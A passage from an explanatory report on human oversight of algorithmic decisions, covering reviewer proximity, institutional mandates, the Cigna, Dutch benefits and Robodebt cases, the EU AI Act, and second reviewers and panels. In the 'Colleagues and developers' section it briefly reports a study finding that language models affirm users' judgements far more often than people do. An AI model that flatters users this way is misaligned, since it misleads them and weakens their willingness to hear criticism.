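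Most of these posts would have needed a reader who understood the context. Three-quarters used slurs or mocked people's identity, 61% accused a whole group of being criminals or a threat, and only about 1% openly called for imminent violence. The count excludes the most dangerous posts, which the group reported immediately. But suitable reviewers may not have solved the problem, because some reports may never have reached a reviewer. Most rejections of reports arrived exactly 96 or 120 hours after submission, and Human Rights Myanmar suspects that the system may have closed some reports automatically at a deadline.

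### Arabic and Hebrew posts

When violence broke out in Israel and Palestine in May 2021, users complained that Meta was removing legitimate posts. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, called for an independent examination of possible bias, and Meta again commissioned BSR. In its 2022 review, BSR found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user. As far as BSR could tell from limited data, Meta had also left up more rule-breaking content in Hebrew than in Arabic.

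BSR found no intentional bias but identified several ways the system could disadvantage Arabic speakers. Meta may have sent posts to reviewers who did not understand the dialect. Their decisions then became training data for the software that detected suspect posts, so the software probably reproduced their mistakes. The software was also likely to be less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects. A contractor's employee, working from a US government list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags. This hid search results for a hashtag people were using to discuss the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam.

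Hebrew reviewers had a much easier job, because the language is more standardised and most of its speakers live in one country. BSR considered the reviewers fluent and very likely to understand the context. Despite their knowledge, Meta missed more of the harmful posts in Hebrew, largely because it had no working software to detect hostile speech in that language and had lost Hebrew-speaking staff just before the crisis.

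In its final update on BSR's recommendations, Meta (2025) reports that in November 2024 it launched a system that sends Arabic posts to the moderators most likely to understand their dialect. The company expects the system to reduce errors, but the update gives no error rates from before or after the launch.

BSR had also recommended that Meta track how common hateful content was against particular groups, including Jews, Muslims and Arabs. Meta decided to take no further action, citing limited resources and other priorities. A moderator may now be better at recognising an insult in Palestinian Arabic, but without such figures nobody can tell whether one group is abused more often than another on the platform.

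### Catching a phrase and missing a rate

The benefits office could make the same improvement and still have the same gap. Suppose its model also writes a one-line summary of each flagged file, and 150 of the 1,500 summaries for group B contain a phrase that most people in the city read as a neutral term for lodgers. In group B's neighbourhoods, the phrase is an old insult for people who live off others.

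A distant reviewer doesn't notice the model's mistake. A reviewer who grew up in the area deletes it, wonders what else the model got wrong and reads the whole file, which shows that the "lodgers" are the applicant's parents. Suppose that 100 of these 150 flags are wrong and that close reviewers clear all the wrong ones they see. If reviewers catch 30% of all other wrong flags in both groups, 350 honest applicants in group A are still refused.

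| Arrangement | Wrong flags cleared, group B | Honest applicants refused, group B | Honest applicant's risk of refusal, B relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody recognises the phrase | 300 | 700 | 2.0 times |
| Five of the 25 reviewers recognise it, random assignment | 314 | 686 | 1.96 times |
| The same five reviewers receive all 150 files | 370 | 630 | 1.8 times |

Sending the files to the five reviewers who recognise the phrase saves 70 honest applicants from refusal. With random assignment, those five would save only 14, because most of the files would go to colleagues who do not recognise it. So an office that hires reviewers who know the people affected also needs a way to send them the relevant files.

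But an honest applicant from group B still faces 1.8 times the risk. The other 900 wrongly flagged applications do not contain the phrase, and the reviewers may find nothing culturally odd about them. If the developer removes the phrase from the model's vocabulary, the close reviewers could reasonably believe they have fixed the bias. They cannot check, because they do not see the applications the model passed.

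Routing also removes a possible hint of bias, since a reviewer who is sent files because they come from group B learns nothing by counting them.

### Reasons to keep some distance

Matching reviewers to a community raises the question of which community, because a moderator often has to judge what one person has written about another. A Burmese speaker from the Buddhist majority may understand a joke about the Rohingya perfectly and still find it funny. BSR described discriminatory beliefs in Myanmar as deep-rooted and pervasive, including among teachers, politicians and religious leaders. It therefore advised Facebook to hire people with different ethnicities, languages and perspectives, and to spot-check for bias. When Wired asked whether Facebook had reviewers for the country's other widely used languages, the company said only that when it received reports in a language it did not cover,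 it worked with people familiar with that language.

A reviewer may also favour people from the same background, as German professionals did in the Joint Research Centre's experiment. In a small community, the reviewer may know the applicant or owe money to the applicant's landlord. Group B may also be divided by class, clan or politics in ways the office's records do not show, and a reviewer close to the group could be on one side.

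Even an impartial member of a community cannot speak for all of it. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) studied slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed as signs of friendship or pride. They asked Black people, LGBTQIA+ people and women to judge posts containing a slur against their own group, with 100 posts for each slur. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement was 0.06 for the slur against Black people, 0.15 for the one against LGBTQIA+ people and 0.21 for the one against women.

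Only six to nine people judged each slur, and the researchers gave them no training, so the exact scores may not apply elsewhere. But agreement this low is a good reason not to treat one reviewer's verdict as the community's. In interviews, participants attributed some of their disagreements to their personal histories, which no demographic form would have recorded.

Knowing the community can also become a burden for a reviewer. Civil society groups in Myanmar were willing to share their knowledge with Facebook but did not want to do its moderation. One interviewee told BSR, "At times it feels as if Facebook has outsourced the job to us". In the benefits office, the one reviewer who speaks the dialect could easily end up translating for everybody else on top of a full caseload. That reviewer would also have to read every insulting summary and face neighbours whose applications the office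 had refused.

Physical distance can give reviewers more freedom to act. Most of the people BSR consulted wanted Facebook staff in Myanmar, but BSR warned that the government could threaten local staff or seize equipment to gain influence over what Facebook removed. In August 2018 Facebook banned the commander-in-chief of Myanmar's armed forces, and BSR doubted it could have done so with staff in the country. BSR recommended that Facebook keep a small part of the team in Myanmar in the long term and the rest in places such as Singapore, Ireland and the United States.

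Distant reviewers have biases too. The annotators who marked African American English as toxic were often following their own assumptions about it. Distance removes personal ties and local pressure, but not general prejudice or ignorance of the dialect.

### Matching reviewers to tasks

An office does not have to choose between close and distant reviewers for everything, because a single file can involve several tasks.

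| Task in the benefits office | Suitable person |
|---|---|
| Explaining a statement in dialect or an unfamiliar document | A close reviewer |
| Checking whether the model applied a benefit rule correctly | A specialist in benefit rules |
| Deciding the claim of someone known to the close reviewer | A reviewer with no ties to the applicant |
| Comparing flag and refusal rates between groups | An analyst with figures for all applications |

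It often helps to separate explaining from deciding. The close reviewer could note that three generations commonly share a home in this community and that the receipt looks genuine, and another reviewer could then decide whether the applicant qualifies. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a test of AI systems in several countries, similarly splits the judgment in two. Its annotators, many of them native speakers from the region concerned, judge separately whether a response is safe and whether it is culturally appropriate, and consult written standards in borderline cases. If reviewers give only one verdict, nobody can tell whether they disagree about the facts of a household or about the rule.

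Written notes can also spread local knowledge and reduce the burden on the people who have it. Once a close reviewer has explained the 1 January birthdays, the office can tell everyone. Notes work less well for irony or new slang, and the study of cultural images shows that readers can interpret even written criteria differently.

To check whether its choice of reviewers affects decisions, the office could have several close reviewers and several distant ones independently judge the same old files. It should keep every verdict, as the DICES dataset does, and compare disagreement within each group with disagreement between the two groups. Suppose that two reviewers from the same group disagree on 20% of files on average, while a close reviewer and a distant one disagree on 35%. The extra 15 percentage points suggest that proximity, or something associated with it, is affecting decisions. If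 both figures were 20%, the comparison would show no sign of such an effect.

Comparing one close reviewer with one distant reviewer would not be enough, because any two people disagree about some files. A single reviewer may also be inconsistent. Vij and colleagues report that annotators occasionally changed their judgement when they reread the same prompt.

A difference between the two sets does not show which is right. For that, the office needs files with known answers, including both wrong and correct flags. Suppose it tries two possible groups of close reviewers on files from group B, with these results:

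| Reviewers | Wrong flags cleared | Correct flags cleared | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant reviewers | 30% | 10% | 0.76 |
| First close group | 60% | 10% | 1.53 |
| Second close group | 60% | 35% | 0.64 |

Both close groups catch twice as many wrong flags as the distant reviewers, but only the first is better at telling honest applications from irregular ones. The second is more lenient and clears more correct flags too, so the office would want the first.

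The office should run the same test with files from group A. If the second group of reviewers is equally lenient with those files, its members are probably lenient in general. If they are lenient only towards group B, they may be favouring it, and the office should not let them be the only reviewers of group B's claims.

Reviewers will disagree on some files where nobody can establish a right answer. The office should ask both sides to explain their decisions before it counts either as mistaken. They may have read an unclear rule in two reasonable ways, in which case the office needs to rewrite the rule, because replacing the reviewers would not help.

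## Giving reviewers the power, time and duty to act

A reviewer who knows the applicants well and judges files accurately will still achieve little if the office allows two minutes per file or punishes people for overriding the model. The institutional mandate consists of the duties, powers, information, time and protection that an institution gives its reviewers. An auditor can check each part of a mandate against rules, logs and interviews, but will struggle to check whether review is "meaningful".

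### Four conditions and seven parts

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that a person can do this effectively only if four conditions hold:

- causal power: the person can change what the system does or what follows from it
- epistemic access: the person knows enough to recognise a risk and what would reduce it
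- self-control: the person can decide on an action and carry it out, which someone exhausted or numbed by boredom may be unable to do
- fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk

On their account, anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome. An effective overseer is morally responsible and also has the right intentions. Effectiveness comes in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting.

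An institution can support a reviewer's epistemic access by providing the whole file, though it cannot order the reviewer to have that access. The table divides the mandate into seven parts that an institution controls and lists the condition each part mainly supports.

| Part of the mandate | What an auditor can check | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to override and to stop the system | Whether reviewers have used it, and whether their decisions stood | Causal power |
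| Access to evidence | Whether reviewers can open the full file, see the reasons for a flag and contact the applicant | Epistemic access |
| Time per case | Hours set aside, divided by cases | Epistemic access |
| Independence from those who profit from the output | Whether targets, pay or promotion depend on the number of refusals | Fitting intentions |
| A duty to report patterns | Whether the job description includes it, and how many reports exist | Fitting intentions |
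| A recipient who must answer | The recipient's name, deadline and past replies | Causal power |
| Protection from reprisal | What happened to people who overrode often or complained | Self-control and fitting intentions |

The duty to report and who receives the report matter most for systemic bias, because an override changes only one case. Suppose again that 500 of group B's 1,000 wrong flags in the benefits office come from a type of employment contract that the model misreads. Each of the 25 reviewers sees about 20 of these flags a year. A reviewer who works out the cause but can only override will help about 20 applicants. If the reviewer reports the cause to someone who must get the model corrected, the office can help all 500.

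The recipient also needs a deadline, since the model produces about 42 of these wrong flags a month. The office could let any reviewer pause one type of flag for a week while a named manager decides what to do. That would be less disruptive than letting one person shut down the whole system.

### A hundred hours for 300,000 denials

Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, is the best-known example of reviewers having almost no time. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on its PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") system. Software picked out claims that did not match Cigna's list of accepted tests and treatments for particular illnesses, and company doctors signed the denials in batches. Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

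According to internal documents the reporters saw, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours in total, less than a third of what one doctor works full time in two months (about 340 hours). Spending one minute on each claim would have taken 5,000 hours, the work of about 15 full-time doctors. At Cigna's reported speed, the reviewers in the benefits office could get through their year's 2,500 flags in 50 minutes.

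Former employees said that Cigna's medical directors also lacked evidence, because they did not see patient records. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in a Maryland man, himself a physician. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read the records and found it justified, and Cigna eventually paid. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

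Two former Cigna doctors said the claims also lacked basic information such as the patient's race and gender. Without it, doctors could not have noticed that one group was getting more denials than another, however much time they had. ProPublica did not report whether that was happening.

Cigna disputes much of this. In a public statement, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as simple software that matches codes and speeds up payment for common, low-cost tests, and said it was not AI or an algorithm. It added that the review does not deny anyone care because it takes place after treatment. In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx was an algorithm, but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary.

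Cigna replied more fully in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court document in which each side summarised its case. It called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but didn't offer another. It said its medical directors reviewed the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim before approving a denial. It also said they would reverse a denial on appeal if they received information showing that the service was necessary.

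A doctor can rubber-stamp the output of a simple list as easily as that of an AI model, so the dispute over the word "algorithm" matters much less here than what the directors could see. Cigna's description does not mention the patient's medical record, which settled the Maryland case.

Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California dismissed their claim for the unpaid benefits. He also found that three of the six named plaintiffs could not challenge PxDx, because Cigna had provided evidence that it had not used the system on their insurance claims and they had offered no evidence that it had.

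Drozd let other claims go ahead. Under the insurance plans, a medical director was to decide what was medically necessary. He held that Cigna could not interpret this as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". At this stage a judge has to accept the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true, so the ruling does not establish what Cigna's doctors did.

One of the other three plaintiffs left the case in August under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), leaving two. The court has not yet decided whether they can represent other patients. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed to finish their written arguments on that question by March 2027. The trial date is 30 November 2027. A similar lawsuit over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

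An organisation can work out in advance how much time its reviewers need. The benefits office could ask a few of them to check sample files with every document open. If a proper check takes 45 minutes on average, 2,500 flags need 1,875 hours a year, or 75 hours per reviewer. If the office sets aside only ten hours per reviewer, they have six minutes per file. Too little time can make careful review impossible, but enough time does not guarantee it, since Beck and colleagues found almost no correlation between time and accuracy.

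### Authority that exists only on paper

A reviewer may have formal authority but no practical way to use it. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they received. The official rules allowed advisers to change a person's category. But the EDPS reports that advisers had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

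In 2020 the UK exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades. According to the EDPS, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and disadvantaged students were disproportionately affected. People looking at the figures as a whole could have detected this harm, but detecting it would not have enabled Ofqual's external advisory group to stop it, because the group had no power to change how the regulator used the algorithm.

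Organizations that let reviewers override an AI's output should record each override. If 60% of the flags in the benefits office are wrong but no reviewer has overridden one in a year, something is stopping them. The office should also check how many overrides managers later reversed, and why.

### What Dutch caseworkers could see and do

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, several parts of the mandate failed at once. The tax authority's benefits service used a model to score applications for risk, and staff manually checked the highest-scoring ones. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the model used whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as a risk indicator, and concluded that this was unlawful and discriminatory.

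According to Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines*, the staff who did the manual checks received no information about why an application had a high score. A caseworker would therefore have known that the system had flagged the application as suspicious, but not that the applicant's nationality had contributed to the score. Most systemic bias shows only across many cases, but a caseworker with a list of the model's risk indicators could have seen the source of this bias and objected after reading a single file.

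Caseworkers also had little room to reduce a demand they thought was out of proportion. *Unprecedented Injustice*, a Dutch parliamentary committee's report of December 2020, describes an all-or-nothing approach in which parents could lose a whole year's benefit over a small shortcoming, such as failing to prove that they had paid all of their own contribution. The country's highest administrative court accepted that reading of the law until October 2019.

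The model was only one part of the scandal, and officials also treated whole groups of parents as suspects because of the childcare agency they used. In a 2017 report, the National Ombudsman criticised the disproportionately harsh treatment of 232 families in one such investigation.

In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a senior legal adviser at the service, wrote a memo saying that the service had acted wrongly in that investigation and should compensate the parents. The service did not follow her advice, and the memo became public only in 2020. Palmen had the evidence, the expertise and the willingness to report a pattern, but nobody who received the memo had to give a reasoned answer by a fixed date. An office that wants to avoid this could require a written reply to every such report and send copies of the report and reply to someone outside the management line.

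### Whose interests the reviewer serves

Reviewers with power, evidence and time may still not use them to protect the people affected. The bankers and recruiters whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed put their employer's interests first, and employers often reinforce that attitude with targets.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and often sent a debt notice when the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices. The EDPS says that they had, in theory, the power and understanding to override the system, but that many processed notices without proper review. Internal policies and performance targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy.

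Cigna's medical directors received a monthly scorecard that showed how fast they had cleared PxDx cases, according to ProPublica. Doctors get no credit on a scorecard like that for opening a file and finding that the patient needed a test. Cigna also had a financial interest in denials. When it considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list in 2014, it estimated that it would deny more than 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid, saving about $2.4 million.

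Sterz and colleagues describe a subtler conflict, in which one person has two jobs. A personnel manager who has to prevent unfairness in an AI hiring system may also have to invite only the best candidates. If the system has wrongly ranked some people low, correcting the unfairness can look like inviting weaker candidates. The benefits office would create the same conflict if it had its fraud team review fraud flags and judged the team by the money it saved. Rewarding reviewers for overrides would be no better, because it would give them a reason to clear irregular claims.

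Reviewers also need to know that overriding the system will not damage their careers. The EDPS argues that operators can influence a system only if they do not fear open or unspoken consequences for overriding it. EU whistleblower rules protect people who report breaches of the AI Act, but a reviewer who clears a flag is not reporting a breach, so the office's own rules need to protect them. An auditor could check whether that protection works by comparing the appraisals and contract renewals of reviewers who override often with those of their colleagues.

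Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who expect to justify their decisions may pay more attention. But requiring a report only for overrides may discourage reviewers from overriding, as the extra typing seemed to do in the experiment by Beck and colleagues. An office that wants explanations should ask for a short one on a random sample of all decisions, including those that uphold a flag.

### The moral crumple zone

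When an automated system causes harm, people often blame the human nearest to it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a person with limited control over a system absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots suddenly had to fly the aircraft by hand with unreliable readings. They made serious mistakes, but Elish argues that the automation had also left them badly prepared to take over. The EDPS quotes her point that jumping into an emergency at the last minute is something "humans do not do well".

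A case from 2018 shows how hard it can be to divide the blame. An Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was reportedly watching a television programme on her phone. US accident investigators found that her distraction had kept her from reacting in time, and that Uber had not done enough to keep its drivers attentive. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was at fault, but Uber had designed a job that required watching a machine for hours with almost nothing to do.

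If moral responsibility requires the causal power, epistemic access and self-control that Sterz and colleagues describe, an organisation that denies a reviewer any of these cannot fairly hold the reviewer responsible for the result. A benefits reviewer who has 45 minutes and the payslip but still upholds an excess-income flag that the payslip disproves deserves some of the blame. A reviewer with six minutes and only a score deserves much less. Neither is to blame for failing to see that honest applicants from group B face twice the risk, because nobody has given either reviewer the figures.

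Blame sometimes reaches senior levels, as it did when the Dutch government resigned in January 2021 over the childcare benefits scandal. But that took a parliamentary inquiry, and the reviewer who signed a decision is much easier to identify than the manager who set the caseload.

### What regulators count as meaningful review

The EDPS defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions, rather than a formality. Effective oversight improves outcomes, for example by preventing harm or promoting fairness. The EDPS adopts the four conditions of Sterz and colleagues, and adds that organisations, rather than individual operators, are responsible for creating them. It also recommends that organisations treat a system as if it were deciding on its own when operators rely heavily on its recommendations. The EDPS offers this as practical advice and states that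 it is not a legal interpretation.

Under the UK Information Commissioner's guidance on AI and data protection, reviewers must actively check a system's recommendation rather than apply it routinely. They need the authority and competence to go against it, and they should weigh it alongside all the available data and any additional factors. If reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they have really assessed its outputs, their decisions may count as solely automated. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it.

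How often a reviewer should agree with a model depends on how often the model is right. If it is right 99% of the time, a conscientious reviewer will agree with it on nearly every case. In the benefits office, where 60% of the flags are wrong, a reviewer who upholds 95% of them is either not checking or not able to act. To interpret an agreement rate, a regulator therefore needs an independent estimate of the model's error rate. The office can get one by fully investigating a random sample of flags.

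The two approaches would also lead to different verdicts on the same office. Suppose its reviewers read every file, have full authority and override every mistaken flag they find, but catch the same share of wrong flags in both groups. They would probably satisfy the UK guidance on human involvement. Under the EDPS's definition, they would prevent some harm, but an honest applicant from group B would still face twice the risk, so it is doubtful that they would be promoting fairness.

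### Who has to provide what under the AI Act

The EU AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. To meet its duties under Article 14, the provider can build suitable measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to take, or both. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. The Article 26 duties start on the same dates as those in Article 14.

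If the benefits office bought its model, the software company would have to supply a way to override a flag and enough information to interpret it. The city would have to choose and train the reviewers and make sure they were allowed to use the override. A city that developed its own model would have both sets of duties.

The company and the city could each deny responsibility for some failures. If reviewers cannot see why the model flagged a file, the company may say that it offers this function, and the city may say that the contract did not include it. The city should therefore settle who will supply each part of the mandate before it signs.

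Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor how a high-risk system operates. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. This comes close to a duty to report patterns, but it applies to the organisation, so the city still needs its own rule for passing a reviewer's suspicion to someone who can suspend the model.

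The Act covers the reviewer's motives less well. Sterz and colleagues, who analysed the text shortly before its final adoption, found that it had provisions for authority, competence and understanding, but almost none for fitting intentions. The Act does not set a minimum time per case or prohibit targets for refusals. An office could still pay trained reviewers with full authority by the number of cases they clear.

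### Colleagues and developers

Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that the quality of oversight depends more on relationships between people than on how one reviewer works with a machine. Lists of powers and duties overlook these relationships because they describe a reviewer working alone. Banks draws on research by Pakarinen and Huising, who found that professionals in fields such as radiology, policing and law develop and maintain their expertise by interacting with others. If so, an organisation needs to do more than hire a qualified reviewer, because that person's ability to oversee an AI system also depends on their relationships with others.

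Banks worries that AI will weaken relationships among the professionals who use it. A precise score or a fluent text can make a question look settled, so people stop asking their colleagues for advice. She cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than people did, and users preferred the models that agreed with them. Reviewers who get used to constant agreement may become less willing to hear criticism from a colleague.

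If four reviewers in the benefits office compare their tallies after one year, they have as much evidence of the excess of files from group B as one reviewer would collect in four years. They can also ask the manager together what share of all applicants come from group B.

Contact between reviewers and developers matters because each group has information the other lacks. For example, a reviewer knows that a certain employment contract is ordinary, while a developer knows how the model processes it. Pakarinen and Huising describe professionals who help to select and correct data, monitor models alongside technical staff and bring their profession's values into the system. The benefits office could hold a monthly meeting where reviewers bring their most puzzling flags and developers have to explain them.

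Banks's essay is theoretical and does not measure whether closer relationships lead reviewers to catch more errors. Such relationships could also do harm, since colleagues who talk a great deal may come to share blind spots, and reviewers who are friendly with the developers may be slow to criticise the model. The argument is strongest if these relationships supplement formal powers. Polish advisers whose managers had banned overrides would still have needed permission to act, even if they had discussed the algorithm with each other every day.

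### More power for a biased reviewer

A stronger mandate also gives biased reviewers more power. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist who oversees a university admissions system and deliberately overrides its high rankings of people of colour. Such a person has causal power, epistemic access and self-control, and would do less damage without them. The bias does not have to be deliberate. Kentucky's judges had full authority to depart from a recommendation, and used it in ways that disadvantaged Black defendants.

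The harm this does depends on which powers the reviewers receive. Suppose the benefits office's reviewers have so little time that they clear only 10% of the wrong flags in each group. The office then gives them a strong mandate, but they find applicants from group A easier to believe. In the last row of the table, the office also lets them refuse applications that the model passed, and they wrongly refuse 200 sound ones, all from group B.

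| Arrangement | Honest applicants refused, group A | Honest applicants refused, group B | Honest applicant's risk of refusal, B relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak mandate, 10% of wrong flags cleared in both groups | 450 | 900 | 2.0 times |
| Strong mandate, 50% cleared in A and 20% in B | 250 | 800 | 3.2 times |
| The same, with power to refuse applications the model passed | 250 | 1,000 | 4.0 times |

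Biased reviewers who can clear flags widen the gap, but honest applicants in both groups are still better off than under the weak mandate. When biased reviewers can add refusals, they leave group B worse off than before. The office could therefore let a reviewer clear a flag alone but require a second person to agree before the reviewer refuses an application the model had passed. A lenient reviewer could still clear irregular claims, so the office would need to recheck a sample of cleared files.

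The duty to report patterns carries less risk. A prejudiced reviewer might report that people from group B cheat more, but the report would not decide anyone's claim. It would start an inquiry by someone who can compare it with figures for all applications.

The office also has to be able to remove a biased reviewer, which can conflict with protecting reviewers from reprisal. A fair reviewer would clear more of group B's flags because those flags are wrong more often, but a manager who dislikes overrides could cite this as evidence of favouritism. The office should therefore base removal decisions on how the reviewer handles test files with known answers from both groups, and never on the number of overrides alone.

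## Deciding whether to add a second reviewer or a panel

Even with a strong mandate, each reviewer in the benefits office reads a flagged file alone. An office that worries about one reviewer's judgement will often consider adding a second. How much this helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes and on what happens when they disagree.

### What a second reviewer catches

Suppose each reviewer clears 30% of the wrong flags and misses 70%. If two reviewers make their mistakes independently, both will miss a given wrong flag 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time. If either may clear a file alone, together they clear the other 51%.

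Colleagues in one office are unlikely to be independent. Error correlation, written r, is the degree to which reviewers miss the same errors. It is 0 if one reviewer's misses are no guide to the other's, and 1 if they always miss the same ones. When each reviewer misses a share m of the wrong flags, the share that both miss is

m² + r × m(1 − m)

If each reviewer misses 70% of biased files (m = 0.7) and their misses have a correlation of 0.5 (r = 0.5), both miss 0.49 + 0.105 = 59.5% of those files, so the pair catches about 40% when either reviewer's flag is enough. If the office acts only when both reviewers flag a file, they catch about 20%, fewer than the 30% one reviewer would catch alone.

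| Arrangement | Wrong flags cleared | Honest applicants refused, group A | Honest applicants refused, group B | Ratio of refusals, B to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 30% | 350 | 700 | 1.41 |
| Two, either may clear, r = 0 | 51% | 245 | 490 | 1.33 |
| Two, either may clear, r = 0.5 | 40.5% | 298 | 595 | 1.37 |
| Two, both must agree to clear, r = 0.5 | 19.5% | 403 | 805 | 1.45 |

The last column again assumes that reviewers uphold every correct flag. The best arrangement lowers the ratio only from 1.41 to 1.33, and in every row an honest applicant from group B is still twice as likely to be refused as one from group A.

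A second reviewer also adds many hours of reading. If either reviewer may clear a file, the second needs to read only the 2,050 files that the first upheld, which would take about 1,540 hours at 45 minutes each. That is about five hours for each additional honest applicant paid if the reviewers are independent, and about ten hours at r = 0.5. Telling the existing reviewers about the employment contract that the model misreads would save 350 more applicants with no extra reading.

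An office can estimate r, the correlation between two reviewers' misses, by giving both reviewers the same planted files. If each misses 70 of 100 wrong flags and their misses are independent, both will miss the same flag in about 49 cases. If both miss the same flag in about 60 cases, r is roughly 0.5. A test with 100 files gives only a rough estimate, but it is enough to distinguish 0.5 from 0.

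### What a panel is worth

A formula from survey sampling converts a panel of n reviewers into an equivalent number of independent ones. If a single verdict has variance v, the average of n independent verdicts has variance v/n. When every pair of reviewers has error correlation r, the variance of the average is v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. Independent reviewers would need to number

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

to produce an average with the same variance. For five reviewers at r = 0.5, the result is 5/3, or about 1.7. All 25 reviewers in the office would be worth about 1.9, and no panel of any size could reach 2, because the result never exceeds 1/r.

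People who favour panels often have the Condorcet jury theorem in mind. Condorcet showed in 1785 that if voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, a majority vote becomes more accurate as the group grows, approaching certainty. If each voter is right 70% of the time, a majority vote among five is right 84% of the time, and among 25 about 98%.

The office's reviewers are not independent in this sense. They see the same risk score, which can anchor all of them. They read the same file, so if a landlord's letter is missing from it, none of them will see the letter. They also had the same training, so if it explained a rule badly, they will probably all misapply that rule.

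The theorem also assumes that each voter is right more than half the time. If voters are right less often than that, adding more of them makes the majority worse. At the catch rates that Beck and colleagues measured, a majority of five independent voters would catch 96% of misspelt or invented values, compared with 82% for one person. For errors that broke a definition, the majority would catch only 18%, compared with 31% for one person. If the errors that harm group B are mostly misapplied rules, a majority vote will miss more of them than a single reviewer would.

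### How people change when they work in pairs

These calculations assume that people judge the same way whether they work alone or with someone else. *Context and Aggregation* (Christensen, Dahl and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 176 participants, who learned to accept or reject images of a red circle according to its size and position. They had to work out the rule from the points they won or lost. Some then judged 200 images alone, and others in pairs. Some pairs accepted an image only if both people accepted it, while others accepted it if either person did.

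"Bias" and "discrimination" in the paper's title are technical terms. "Discrimination" means the ability to tell good images from bad ones, not unequal treatment of groups.

| Arrangement, last 50 images | Good images wrongly rejected | Bad images wrongly accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 15% | 11% | 87% |
| Both must accept | 29% | 7% | 82% |
| Either may accept | 4% | 24% | 86% |

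The figures for pairs come from the basic version of each arrangement. Pairs were right 81% to 86% of the time across all the versions, so none did better than people working alone. The decision rule mainly changed which mistakes they made.

When both people in a pair had to accept an image, participants became more lenient, which partly offset the strictness of the rule. When either could accept it, they did not become stricter. In most positions, people in pairs also became worse at telling good images from bad. Christensen and colleagues think this was mainly because participants had less to learn from, since they got less feedback and saw images that their partner had already filtered. People may also have tried less hard because someone else was involved, but the researchers doubt that this was the main cause.

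Judging circles is very different from judging benefit claims, but a benefits office could easily create the same conditions. A second reviewer who reads only files that a colleague has upheld sees a filtered sample, knows what the colleague decided and may never learn who was right. The office should therefore test reviewers in the pairs they will work in, because their individual catch rates may not hold when they work together.

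### Two readers for every mammogram

Breast screening has long used second reviewers. In the NHS programme, two specialists read each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. Disagreements go to arbitration, and at some centres every recall does too.

Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, studied what a second reader adds. Four radiologists read mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer, and could see the marks of a first reader (another radiologist or an AI). They found 88% of the cancers overall, but in the 52 readings where the first reader had missed a cancer, they found it only 20 times (38%). These counts imply a correlation of about 0.6 between the first and second readers' errors. Some cancers are hard for anyone to see, and the first reader's marks may also have drawn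 the second reader's attention away from the cancer.

The radiologists' odds of correcting a wrong opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI as when it came from a colleague. They also corrected more errors when they knew the source of the marks (19%) than when they did not (14%). The Greek teachers, by contrast, corrected less of a harsh grade when it came from an AI. The radiologists had received information about the AI's accuracy and common failures, which may have helped. But their extra scrutiny did not make up for the AI's many false alarms. Final decisions were right 81% of the time after an AI's first reading and 85% after a radiologist's.

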